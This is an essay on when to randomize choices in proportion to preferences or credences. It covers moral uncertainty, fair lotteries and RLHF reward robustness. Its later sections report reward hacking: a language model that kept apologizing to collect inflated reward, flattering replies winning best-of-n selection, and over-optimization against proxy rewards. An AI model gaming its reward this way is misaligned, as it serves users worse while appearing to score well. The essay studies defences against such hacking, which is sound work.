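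Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, instead modify Thompson sampling to search for an action that is close enough to the best and takes less information to identify. They show that its advantage over ordinary Thompson sampling can be arbitrarily large when time matters. In the suitcase example, a player who accepts any payoff within 1 point of the best possible can pass immediately, without knowing any digit of the combination.

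## Moral uncertainty and proportional chances

Acting on a moral view doesn't reveal whether it is right, whereas a player who keeps guessing a suitcase combination eventually learns it. Someone may be 70% confident that only humans matter morally and 30% confident that all sentient creatures do, and act on either view for years without seeing a result that shows which is right. Any argument for matching under moral uncertainty therefore can't rely on the value of learning.

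*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) gives the example of Abdullah, who runs a grant programme. He can fund cash transfers to poor communities, leaflets promoting veganism, or the local eradication of a disease that mostly affects humans but also harms some animals. He is torn between a version of utilitarianism on which only humans count and one on which all sentient creatures do. Under each theory, each grant has a level of choiceworthiness, which is the strength of the moral reasons for choosing it. The example doesn't specify Abdullah's credences, so suppose he has 70% credence in the first theory and 30% in the second.

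| Grant | Humans-only theory (70%) | All-species theory (30%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 | 10.0 |
| Vegan leaflets | 0 | 20 | 6.0 |
| Disease eradication | 9 | 15 | 10.8 |

### Choosing a grant

If Abdullah follows the theory he thinks most likely, he funds cash transfers. This ignores how much is at stake, because disease eradication is only slightly worse than cash transfers on the humans-only theory and much better on the other. The rule's result also depends on how one divides up the theories. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism, split equally between ten versions of it, and 10% in egoism. Egoism is then the most likely theory, although the person is 90% sure that it is wrong.

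In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend maximizing expected choiceworthiness, which treats moral theories the way expected utility theory treats possible states of the world. Under this approach, Abdullah would average each grant's scores across the theories, weighted by his credences, and fund disease eradication. A lottery between grants can't have a higher expected score than the grant with the best average, for the same reason that matching can't beat maximizing under one fixed score.

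But the averages require a common scale. If the all-species scores were five times as large relative to the humans-only ones, neither theory's ranking would change, but the leaflets would have the highest average, at 30 against 28.8 for disease eradication and 22 for cash. With a large enough multiplier, a theory with 1% credence could determine the choice, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. It is hard to see how to determine the right multiplier, and some philosophers deny that there is one.

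Greaves and Cotton-Barratt examine a rule that needs no common scale. The theories bargain over their scores, as the hypotheses could in the suitcase example, by a formula that economists call the Nash bargaining solution. Each theory's gain is measured from a disagreement point, which stands for what would happen without a deal. The rule picks the option, or lottery over options, with the highest value of

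(humans-only gain)^0.7 × (all-species gain)^0.3

Suppose the disagreement point gives each theory its lowest score among the three grants, 0 for humans-only and 10 for all-species. Disease eradication then has gains of 9 and 5, for a credence-weighted product of about 7.5. The other two grants have products of 0, because each gives one theory no gain. Multiplying all of one theory's scores by five multiplies every product by the same factor, so it cannot change the choice.

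Garrabrant's worry about the choice of zero applies to the disagreement point. In the full example, Abdullah also receives an application to inject rats with random chemicals, which scores 0 on the humans-only theory and −50 on the other. Nobody would fund it, but if the disagreement point uses the lowest scores among all four applications, cash transfers beat disease eradication by 17.1 to 16.3. To avoid this, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest leaving out any option that is worse than another on one theory and no better on the rest.

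The disease grant is a good compromise, and while it is available Abdullah has no reason to match. Without it, he must choose between cash and leaflets. If he funds cash with probability π, the gains for the two theories are 10π and 10(1 − π). Their weighted product has the same form as Garrabrant's score for the drinks, so the best π is 70%. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that bargaining always leads to matching when two theories disagree about two options and the disagreement point gives each theory its worse score.

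| Rule | With the disease grant | Cash or leaflets only |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest theory | Cash | Cash |
| Expected choiceworthiness, scores as given | Disease eradication | Cash |
| Expected choiceworthiness, all-species scores × 5 | Leaflets | Leaflets |
| Nash bargaining | Disease eradication | 70% cash, 30% leaflets |
| Moral parliament | Disease eradication | Cash |

### A parliament that expects a lottery

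The moral parliament in the last row comes from *Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom, 2009). Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Abdullah's parliament would have 70 humans-only delegates and 30 all-species delegates.

Under ordinary majority voting, the 70 would have no reason to negotiate, because they could vote for cash transfers and get a score of 10. Newberry and Ord therefore favour proportional chances voting, in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. It resembles random dictatorship, which adopts the choice of one voter drawn at random, except that the delegates can make deals before they vote.

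Without a deal, Abdullah's delegates give cash transfers a 70% chance and leaflets a 30% chance. The expected score is 7 on the humans-only theory and 13 on the all-species theory. If they all vote for disease eradication, the scores are 9 and 15, so both groups gain. The 70 humans-only delegates could insist on keeping some votes for cash transfers, but the 30 all-species delegates would refuse any deal that kept more than 40, so the disease grant would still get most of the votes.

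In both Bostrom's proposal and Newberry and Ord's, the delegates bargain in the belief that a lottery will decide, but in fact the option with the most votes wins. Bostrom says that this avoids the downside of randomizing. Newberry and Ord want to prevent an option that almost every delegate rejects from winning by luck. Real politicians would soon notice the deception, but the delegates are imaginary, so we can stipulate that they don't. If cash and leaflets are the only options, the delegates have nothing to trade, and Abdullah funds cash transfers every time.

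A reader commenting on *Resolving moral uncertainty with randomization* calls this last step "a bit too ad hoc" and says it gives up much of the appeal of random voting. The post begins with a model that does run the lottery, in which someone with 20% credence in Kantian ethics follows it in 20% of cases. It then points out a serious flaw. Suppose every theory permits not punching someone, but only one permits punching them. If the lottery picks that theory, the model treats both options as equally acceptable. Bargaining would fix this, since the permissive theory's delegates lose nothing by agreeing not to punch.

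Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, consider both holding a real lottery and choosing the option that an imagined lottery would make most likely. In one of their cases, a runaway trolley will kill two strangers unless you push a man called George into its path. You have 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing him and 90% in one that forbids it. No trade between the theories is possible, so a real lottery would give George a 10% chance of being pushed to his death. One of the three philosophers finds randomizing here plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Choosing the most likely option instead would spare George. They leave the choice between the two approaches open.

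The stronger part of their case concerns money, which a donor can divide without a lottery. Jane is torn between a theory that favours deworming pills and one that favours soup kitchens, and they think she should split her donations in proportion to her credences. Each theory starts with a share of her money and may trade with the others. Trading matters because a proportional split can achieve nothing on either theory, as when Jane is equally torn between a theory that favours more births and one that favours fewer, and gives half her money to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity. They score that split 0 on both theories, and giving everything to a malaria charity 3 on both.

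An argument for splitting money does not necessarily support a lottery. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that if value rises in proportion to spending, their bargaining rule rates splitting a budget 70/30 between two causes as no better or worse than giving the whole budget to one of them, chosen by a lottery with 70/30 odds. They doubt that people who want to split the budget would be just as happy with the lottery, and they count this against the rule.

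They also find that deciding one question at a time can lead to needless randomizing. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must donate either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She thinks two moral theories are equally likely to be right. On one, extinction risk matters most, and killing the one is slightly better than letting two die. On the other, not killing matters most, and donating to the homeless is slightly better than reducing extinction risk. Under the bargaining rule, she should toss a fair coin for each choice if she treats them separately, which gives an expected score of 0 on both theories. If she considers them together, she should let the two die and fund work on extinction risk, which scores 9 on both.

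Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a decision should cover every plan the person can decide on at that moment. Jenny can easily decide both questions at once, so she should take the compromise. This resolves her case, but it makes whether to randomize depend on how far ahead someone can plan.

### Fair chances for people

One defence of lotteries between people is that ignoring a person can wrong them. This defence does not apply to lotteries between theories, because Abdullah does not wrong the humans-only theory by ignoring it.

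The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that the value of a social outcome must be a weighted sum of individual utilities if individual and social preferences both obey expected utility theory and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 with a two-person example. Suppose Ann and Ben both need a medicine and there is only one dose, worth 1 to whoever gets it. Giving it to Ann produces a total of 1, and so does tossing a coin, so Harsanyi's rule ranks them equally. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Ben a fair chance.

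The philosopher John Broome explains this with the idea of a claim, a duty owed to a particular person to give them a good. He argues that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. When the good is indivisible, giving each person a chance of it is a partial substitute. *The equality of lotteries* (Saunders, 2008) similarly defends equal chances as a surrogate for people's equal claims. The paper followed an outcry over Brighton and Hove's use of a lottery to allocate school places. Broome thinks fairness must be weighed against the total amount of good and can be outweighed by it.

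Ann and Ben have equal claims, so their case supports a 50/50 lottery. A defence of matching needs groups of different sizes. Lawlor (2006), in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, sets out the best-known example, which comes from John Taurek. A rescuer has a supply of a drug that can save either David, who needs all of it, or five other people, who each need a fifth. Philosophers have defended three main answers:

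| Rule | David's chance | Chance for each of the five | Average lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the greater number | 0% | 100% | 5 |
| Toss a fair coin | 50% | 50% | 3 |
| Lottery weighted by group size | 17% | 83% | 4.33 |

Taurek thought that the rescuer could save whichever group she liked, but that a coin toss would be fair. He denied that five deaths add up to a worse loss than one, since no one suffers more than their own death. T. M. Scanlon replied that the rescuer should save the greater number. He argued that if a coin toss is right with one person on each side, adding a second person to one side should make some difference, or the rescuer would be ignoring that person's life.

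A weighted lottery also lets each extra person make a difference, by raising their group's chances. So Scanlon's argument counts against the coin toss, but it alone is not enough to decide between a weighted lottery and saving the five. Frances Kamm discussed weighted lotteries in 1985 as "proportional chances". Saunders (2009), in *A Defence of Weighted Lotteries in Life Saving Cases*, argues that objections by Scanlon and Iwao Hirose fail to show that such lotteries are unfair.

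*The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries* (2020) rejects the compromise, arguing that it is disrespectful to the people whose lives are at stake. Another objection, in the spirit of Harsanyi, is that all six people would prefer the rule of saving the greater number if they had to choose before knowing who would be David. Each would have an 83% chance of survival under that rule and only 72% under the weighted lottery. The reply is that David knows his position when the rescuer decides, and that his claim is against being abandoned then.

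Like the 70/30 policy for coffee and tea drinkers, the weighted lottery maximizes the product of everyone's chances. The bargaining rule would therefore select it if the six people had equal weight and the disagreement point were death for everyone. Someone who accepts that way of balancing claims has a reason to make the chances exactly proportional, but believing only that David deserves some chance is as consistent with giving him 5% as 17%.

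### The independence axiom

Diamond's preference for the coin conflicts with independence, a basic axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, if A is at least as good as B, then a lottery with A as a prize must be at least as good as the same lottery with B in its place.

Suppose giving the medicine to Ann is at least as good as giving it to Ben. By the axiom, if we take any lottery between them and replace the outcome where Ben gets the medicine with one where Ann gets it, the new lottery is at least as good as the old one. The new lottery always gives the medicine to Ann, so no lottery between Ann and Ben can be better than giving it to Ann. This holds for any odds, so the argument rules out strictly preferring a 70/30 lottery as well as a 50/50 one.

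*On The Independence Axiom* describes three of the four standard axioms as relatively uncontroversial and argues that expected utility theory depends mostly on the fourth, independence. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out the usual defence of the axioms, which is that people who violate them make bad choices in problems with several stages. Diamond's preference seems to lead to such a problem. If the coin lands in Ann's favour, the choice is again between giving her the medicine and tossing a coin. Someone who always prefers the toss would keep tossing and never give the medicine to anyone.

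Garrabrant rejects the axiom. In *Geometric Rationality*, he groups Nash bargaining and Thompson sampling with other methods that tend to maximize a geometric average. One of his examples is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who must choose a city. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, but Bob may get a job in California, which he would like even more. The following values reproduce his example:

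| City | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| California | 1 | 10 | 10 |

If the couple maximize the product of their expected values, they prefer Boston to Atlanta. Now suppose there is an 80% chance that Bob gets the job and they move to California. With Boston as the fallback, the expected values are 1 for Alice and 9 for Bob, a product of 9. With Atlanta they are 1.4 and 8.2, a product of about 11.5. The chance of California reverses their preference between the other two cities, which violates independence. Garrabrant thinks this is reasonable, because Bob has already had a good chance of getting what he wants.

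A trader might try to exploit the couple by offering, if the job falls through, to switch them from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. Garrabrant answers that they would refuse and keep to their original plan. This avoids the loss, but it means that Bob's chance of a job he did not get still affects where they live.

One commenter objected that the couple would do better to choose Boston and have Bob compensate Alice. Garrabrant replied that he was assuming they couldn't do this efficiently. The commenter also objected more generally that a rule for settling disputes within a group is a mechanism, and that calling its results the group's preferences is misleading. A mechanism can be useful because it is fair, or because it gives people a reason to negotiate, even if it lacks the consistency we expect of a rational person. Garrabrant asked why Bob can have preferences if the couple cannot, since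 he thinks it also makes sense for one person to balance different kinds of desires this way.

The distinction suits the moral parliament. Newberry and Ord use the imagined lottery to encourage deals, then discard it, so they need not claim that a lottery is better than both of its outcomes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's bargaining rule does imply this, and they acknowledge that the rule violates independence. They don't treat the violation as an objection in itself, because any real alternative to maximizing expected choiceworthiness must break some axiom of expected utility theory. But they tentatively conclude that at least one version of maximizing is better than bargaining, partly because of problems like Jenny's.

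### Fairness as part of the outcome

Defenders of the coin toss can also keep the independence axiom by describing the outcomes more fully. "Ann gets the medicine after a fair draw" is a different outcome from "Ann gets it because the doctor chose her". If fairness is worth f, the coin toss leads to an outcome worth 1 + f whoever wins, and choosing Ann directly leads to an outcome worth 1. Preferring the toss then doesn't violate the axiom, because the toss is no longer a mixture of the two original outcomes. The fuller description also solves the problem of endless tossing, since a second draw adds nothing once a fair one has taken place.

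If people may count every fact about how they chose as part of the outcome, independence no longer rules out any choice. Broome answers that two outcomes count as different only if the difference makes it reasonable to prefer one to the other. Unfairness to Ben passes this test, since he has a claim to the medicine and a complaint if nobody considers that claim.

Counting fairness as part of the outcome is not enough to make the weighted lottery the best choice. In the rescue case, the lottery saves on average two-thirds of a life less than saving the five, so its fairness must be worth at least that much. And if any draw that includes David is equally fair, the rescuer should give him the smallest chance that counts as including him, since any higher chance lowers the expected number of lives saved. Proportional odds require Broome's stronger idea that chances should reflect the strength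 of claims, and the assumption that five people's claims combine to give their group five times David's chance.

This defence works less well for Abdullah. The people and animals affected by his grant may have claims on him, but his 30% credence in the all-species theory reflects his own uncertainty and doesn't give anyone a claim to 30% of his decisions. If he wants to fund leaflets 30% of the time, he needs a reason other than fairness to the theory.

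## Protection against a wrong reward function

A reward function can be wrong in ways its designers never considered. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains that a reward model's score is only a proxy for goals such as helpfulness and accuracy, which people can judge only by checking carefully. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

If a reward model overrates an answer, spreading probability over several answers might limit the damage, because users would also see the others. Whether this helps depends on the kinds of mistakes the reward model makes.

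### How optimization selects errors

Suppose a reward model scores 100 replies. Their true quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. On average, the top-scoring reply has a score of about 3.5 but a true quality of only 1.8, because a reply is more likely to come top if the model overrates it.

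Maximizing is still the best choice, even though the top-scoring reply is worse than its score suggests. A reply picked at random has an average quality of 0, and one sampled by softmax at temperature 1 averages about 0.9.

Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose the scores are accurate except that one reply in 1,000 is empty flattery, with a quality of 0 and a score of 100. The system uses best-of-n sampling, which means it draws n replies and gives the user the one with the highest score.

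| Replies drawn | Average score of the chosen reply | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 11.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 64.4 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0 |

The score keeps rising, but quality peaks and then falls as the system becomes almost certain to find a flattering response. Researchers call this over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in 2023, using a stronger reward model as the standard of quality. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they found that too much optimization against a weaker model can lower quality by that standard, both in reinforcement learning and in best-of-n sampling.

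*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies. The language model kept apologizing to collect the inflated rewards until training collapsed. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways that optimizing a metric can fail, so one safeguard may not work against all of them.

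### Reward plus entropy as a worst case

Eysenbach and Levine prove that a softmax policy is the best protection against one particular kind of error. They imagine an adversary who sees the policy and then changes the rewards to make it do as badly as possible. Xiao and colleagues restate the result for language models. Let d(y) be the amount that the adversary takes off the reward for answer y, with a negative value meaning an increase. The changes must satisfy

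log Σ e^d(y) ≤ ε

The left side is the log-sum-exp of the changes, and ε is a fixed limit. For a given policy π, the adversary wants the largest possible average cut, Σ π(y)d(y). A Lagrange multiplier shows that e^d(y) should be proportional to π(y), so the adversary cuts most where the policy puts most probability. Using the whole limit gives

d(y) = ε + log π(y)

The average cut is therefore ε + Σ π(y) log π(y). The second term is minus the policy's entropy, which leaves

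worst-case reward = expected reward + entropy − ε

Since ε is a constant, the policy with the best worst case is the one that maximizes expected reward plus entropy. Setting the derivatives to zero makes r(y) − log π(y) the same for every answer, so π(y) is proportional to e^(r(y)). This is softmax at temperature 1, which matches the 70/30 split between coffee and tea.

The drinks example uses a limit of log 2, or about 0.69, which is the smallest limit that allows the adversary to leave both rewards unchanged.

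| Share of coffee | Expected reward if the scores are right | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| 90% | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 100% | 0.85 | 0.15 |

Against the 70/30 policy, the adversary lowers coffee's reward by 0.34, from 0.85 to 0.51, and raises tea's from 0 to 0.51. Both drinks then have the same reward, so no other mix would earn the system more. If the system always suggests coffee, the adversary can lower coffee's reward by almost 0.69. To do so, the adversary has to raise tea's reward enormously, but the system gains nothing from the increase because it never suggests tea.

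Matching costs about 0.25 if the scores are right and raises the guarantee by about 0.36.

### What the adversary can and cannot do

The guarantee covers only errors within the limit. With a limit of log 2, the adversary cannot take more than 0.69 off any reward, and it cannot lower the rewards for both drinks at once. Errors in real reward models are not restricted in this way, so a model can overrate one reply without underrating another.

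In Eysenbach and Levine's original version, ε is 0, which forces the adversary to raise every reward. They acknowledge that each reward function in their set is therefore easier than the original. In their plots, a higher temperature also appeared to make a policy robust to fewer reward functions. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) corrects this by using the policy's distance from a uniform policy instead of its entropy. For two drinks, this gives the log 2 limit, and a higher temperature now protects against more errors, as one would expect.

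A different set of possible errors leads to a different best policy:

| What the adversary may do | Best share of coffee |
|---|---|
| Cut each reward by up to a fixed amount | 100% |
| Change rewards within the log-sum-exp limit | 70% |
| Make changes twice as large as that limit allows | 60% |
| Cut the two rewards by 0.5 in total | 100% |
| Cut the two rewards by 1 in total | 50% |

In the first row, the adversary lowers every policy's reward by the same amount, so maximizing is still best. The third row corresponds to softmax at temperature 2 and happens to give the same mix as the square-root rule for repeated guesses. If the adversary's total cuts are limited, the best policy switches from always choosing coffee to an even split when the limit passes 0.85, and it is never a 70/30 split.

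The adversary argument supports exact matching only if the reward model's errors have the right form and scale. The scale of the Bradley–Terry rewards comes from how consistently people choose coffee over tea, and it has no connection to how wrong the reward model might be.

Softmax gives little protection against a large overestimate. Softmax at temperature 1 weights each reply by the exponential of its score. If one worthless reply scores 10 points above each of 999 good ones, its weight is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times that of each good reply, and softmax picks it 96% of the time. Similarly, if 70% of annotators share a mistaken belief, a policy that matches their preferences repeats the mistake 70% of the time.

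### Staying close to a trusted policy

The penalty that developers add for moving away from the starting model also guards against reward errors. If π₀ is the starting model's policy, called the reference policy, and β is the strength of the penalty, the standard method maximizes

expected reward − β × KL divergence of π from π₀

The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y)e^(r(y)/β), where π₀ is the reference policy. When the reference is not uniform, this distorts people's preference shares, but nonsense stays unlikely if the reference rarely produces it.

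Brekelmans and colleagues show that this penalty also corresponds to an adversary that can change the reward. At β = 1, the adversary can lower an answer's reward by at most log(1/π₀(y)). That is 0.69 for an answer the reference gives half the time, and 13.8 for one it gives once in a million. The method therefore allows for larger reward errors on rarer answers, but the allowance grows slowly as answers become rarer.

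Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that it grows too slowly. A reward model learns from replies that the reference policy produced, so it has little evidence about replies that the reference rarely gives. They replace the KL penalty with one based on chi-squared divergence, which depends on the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over the new policy's answers. For a policy that always gives one particular answer, the penalties at β = 1 are:

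| Reference probability of the answer | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.7 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 1,000,000 |

In the example with one overrated reply among 1,000 and a uniform reference, that reply still has a probability of 96% under the KL penalty, compared with 0.6% under the chi-squared penalty. But the chi-squared penalty would also lower the probability of a reply that deserved its high score, so developers have to choose a penalty strength that does not suppress real improvements too much.

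Huang and colleagues apply the idea to direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their version changes one line of the method. They prove that the amount of data it needs to compete with a good policy depends on how well the data cover that policy. Methods that don't account for uncertainty need an amount that depends on the policy the data cover worst. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and they show that no method can have this guarantee for preferences in general. Collecting new human judgments during training also reduces over-optimization, but it is expensive.

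### When good behaviour hides a bad measure

A measure can work well until a system optimizes it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give the example of self-driving cars that help regulate traffic. Under ordinary human driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes, so speed looks like a good proxy. Optimizing speed changes how the cars drive and can break the correlation. Laidlaw and colleagues say reward hacking has occurred when optimizing a correlated proxy leads to a lower true reward than the original policy earned.

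One study compared penalties in simulations of traffic, pandemic control and blood-sugar regulation, and in RLHF. The most effective penalties measured changes in both the situations the system reached and the actions it took. Penalties based on chi-squared divergence often led to a higher true reward than those based on KL divergence, and the results were less sensitive to the strength of the penalty.

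Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, look for the policy with the best result under the worst reward function that has a given correlation, ρ, with the proxy. If the policy visits only situations and actions that the reference also visits, its true reward exceeds the reference's by at least

ρg − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − g²)

Here g is the policy's gain on the proxy, χ² is its chi-squared divergence from the reference, and the formula measures both rewards in standard deviations. Suppose a policy gains 2 on the proxy and has a divergence of 8. With a correlation of 0.8, the formula guarantees an improvement of at least 0.4. With a correlation of 0.6, the lower bound is −0.4, so the policy could be worse than the reference.

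In five simulated environments, this method had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. But no method can guarantee results for actions that the reference policy never takes, because the correlation doesn't constrain their rewards, so the adversary can make them arbitrarily bad.

### Extreme errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely when errors in the reward have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are not very rare. Suppose one reply in a million has a mistaken reward of 1,000. Raising the probability of that reply to 1% adds 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.08. If instead one reply in a trillion has a mistaken reward of a million, raising its probability to one in 100,000 also adds 10, and the divergence falls to about 0.00015.

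A policy can therefore earn an enormous reward while staying very close to the reference and giving users no better answers. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The chi-squared measure is harder to get around in this example, since the average ratio is about 101 in both cases, compared with 1 for the reference, but it could also fail if the tails were even heavier.

The result reverses when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. In that case, if quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit. Light tails alone do not guarantee this, and Kwa and colleagues think that errors in practice probably depend on quality.

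They also tested two open-source reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. In one test, they searched directly for text that the Starling 7B model would overrate. The best text they found scored 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3 for ordinary replies. But it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would give a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. These results suggest that the two models were not vulnerable to this failure, but they are weak evidence about larger models or other sources of reward. A bounded reward would rule out this failure.

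*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that KL penalties on each word or word fragment reduce reward hacking significantly but restrict what the model can learn, which can make its replies worse. *PIRA* (2025) makes a similar criticism and adds that combining several reward models gives only partial protection. Averaging does not remove a mistake that all the reward models share.

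### Quantilizers

Another safeguard limits how far a system can favour any action, however high the action scores. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) announced Jessica Taylor's proposal for such a system, called a "quantilizer". Its example is a system that is told to make money on the stock market and disregards whether it causes a crash.

As *When to use quantilization* explains, a quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those people normally take. It ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. With q = 10%, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as in the base distribution. Expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of the base distribution, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Among all policies with this guarantee, the quantilizer has the highest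 expected score.

If people choose coffee 70% of the time and the system uses their choices as its base, q = 1 matches those choices exactly and q = 0.7 gives coffee every time. A different reason to match is that a system that copies people's choices causes no more hidden harm on average than they do. The intuition in *When to use quantilization* is that designers may forget some failures when they write a reward function, but probably won't overlook mistakes they often make themselves.

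The protection depends on the base distribution being safe. It also weakens when harm depends on a combination of choices made separately. A quantilizer that picks from the top eighth of all pairs of actions can multiply the expected harm by at most 8. If it picks each action separately from its own top eighth, it can multiply the expected harm by 64. Ten separate choices, each from the top half, can multiply it by 1,024. A chatbot that answers many related requests could have this problem.

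### When a cautious option is better than a lottery

Softmax gives every reply a nonzero probability. If a dangerous reply scores 5 points below a safe one, softmax at temperature 1 produces it about once in 150 requests. Bad replies that are each unlikely can also be likely in total. With one good reply and 1,000 bad ones that each score 5 points lower, the good reply appears only 13% of the time.

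Xiao and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a small language model, OPT-1.3B, with the reward-plus-entropy rule. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, was 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard training. The high figure reflected replies that did not read like human writing. They suggest that meaningless strings vastly outnumber sensible replies and that the reward model had not learned to score them properly.

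In high-stakes choices, the best protection may be an option outside these lotteries. Suppose a doctor has 70% credence in one illness and 30% in another. The right treatment is worth 10 and the wrong one is worth −100. Always choosing the likelier treatment has an expected value of −23, and matching has an expected value of about −36. Giving neither treatment is worth 0. Testing to identify the illness and then treating it is worth 9 if the test reduces the value by 1.

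*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) warns that avoiding all action is safe but makes predictions useless, while maximizing expected value can carry a significant chance of a poor outcome. Eysenbach and Levine likewise point out that a policy robust to every possible reward often has to do nothing. Asking a person can avoid both problems if that person knows the answer and the decision can wait. When an AI suggests drinks, asking every time could annoy users more than an occasional wrong guess would.

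## How language models are trained to match preferences

Standard RLHF can sometimes match people's preferences without any change. In one special case, its KL penalty leaves coffee at exactly 70%.

For a single prompt, developers want the policy π that maximizes

Σ π(y)r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

where π₀ is the starting model and β is the strength of the penalty. To find it, define a target distribution

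π*(y) = π₀(y)e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π₀(y)e^(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. If we put this in place of the reward, the π₀ terms cancel and the objective becomes

β log Z − β × KL divergence of π from π*

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π*. Standard RLHF is therefore a kind of matching, but its target combines people's preferences with the starting model's probabilities.

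For the two drinks, the formula says that training multiplies the starting model's odds of coffee by (7/3)^(1/β).

| Starting model's share of coffee | β | Trained model's share of coffee |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 70% |
| 70% | 1 | 84% |
| 90% | 1 | 95% |
| 10% | 1 | 21% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 99.98% |

When β is 1, the trained model matches the preference shares only if the starting model was equally likely to suggest coffee or tea. If the starting model has already learned the 70/30 split from human writing, the trained model suggests coffee 84% of the time, because training applies the same preference a second time. If the starting model suggests coffee only 10% of the time, the trained model still suggests tea about four times in five, although most people prefer coffee.

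Adjusting β doesn't solve the problem in general. If the starting model suggests coffee 60% of the time, a β of about 1.9 gives 70%, but other prompts would need other values. If the starting model suggests coffee 90% of the time, no value of β gives 70%, because the reward can only raise coffee's share.

### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for cases where the trained model gives almost no probability to the answer a minority prefers. Either a small β or a starting model that heavily favours one answer can cause this.

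*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents a model from collapsing onto a few outputs, in the sense that any answer the starting model might give keeps some probability. This guarantee is too weak to protect a minority, because even a policy that suggests tea once in 4,800 requests, as in the last row of the table, satisfies it.

Lopsided starting models seem to be common. Xiao and colleagues took two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and drew two replies to each prompt. In most pairs, the starting model gave one reply a far higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Xiao and colleagues suspect that length is part of the cause. A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the reply's probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities. If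 each extra token halves the probability, a reply with ten more tokens is about 1,000 times less likely, however much people like it.

A different penalty on distance from the starting model would not produce matching. Xiao and colleagues show that the starting model's probabilities still affect the result with any penalty from a broad family that includes chi-squared divergence, though the chi-squared penalty may protect better against reward errors.

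In *Alignment as Distribution Learning*, Yun, Kim and colleagues argue more broadly that the standard RLHF objective "incentivizes degenerate, deterministic solutions", and that direct preference optimization inherits the problem. They instead assume that people's comparisons carry information about a target language model, and they try to recover that model. If the comparisons are linked to the target as assumed, their three training methods have an error bound proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons, so doubling the data halves the bound. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) reports that these methods were competitive with existing ones, with gains in several tests of summarizing and chat.

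### The penalty that produces matching

Xiao and colleagues looked for a penalty that would give exact matching whatever the rewards are. Let R(π) be an extra reward that depends only on an answer's probability. The policy then maximizes

Σ πᵢ(rᵢ + R(πᵢ))

With a Lagrange multiplier λ, the first-order condition for each answer is

rᵢ + R(πᵢ) + πᵢR′(πᵢ) = λ

Under matching, each probability is proportional to e^(rᵢ), so rᵢ equals log πᵢ plus a constant. Substituting this gives

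R(π) + πR′(π) = −log π + constant

and differentiating once more removes the constant:

πR″(π) + 2R′(π) + 1/π = 0

The first two terms are the second derivative of πR(π). Integrating twice and dividing by π gives every solution:

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

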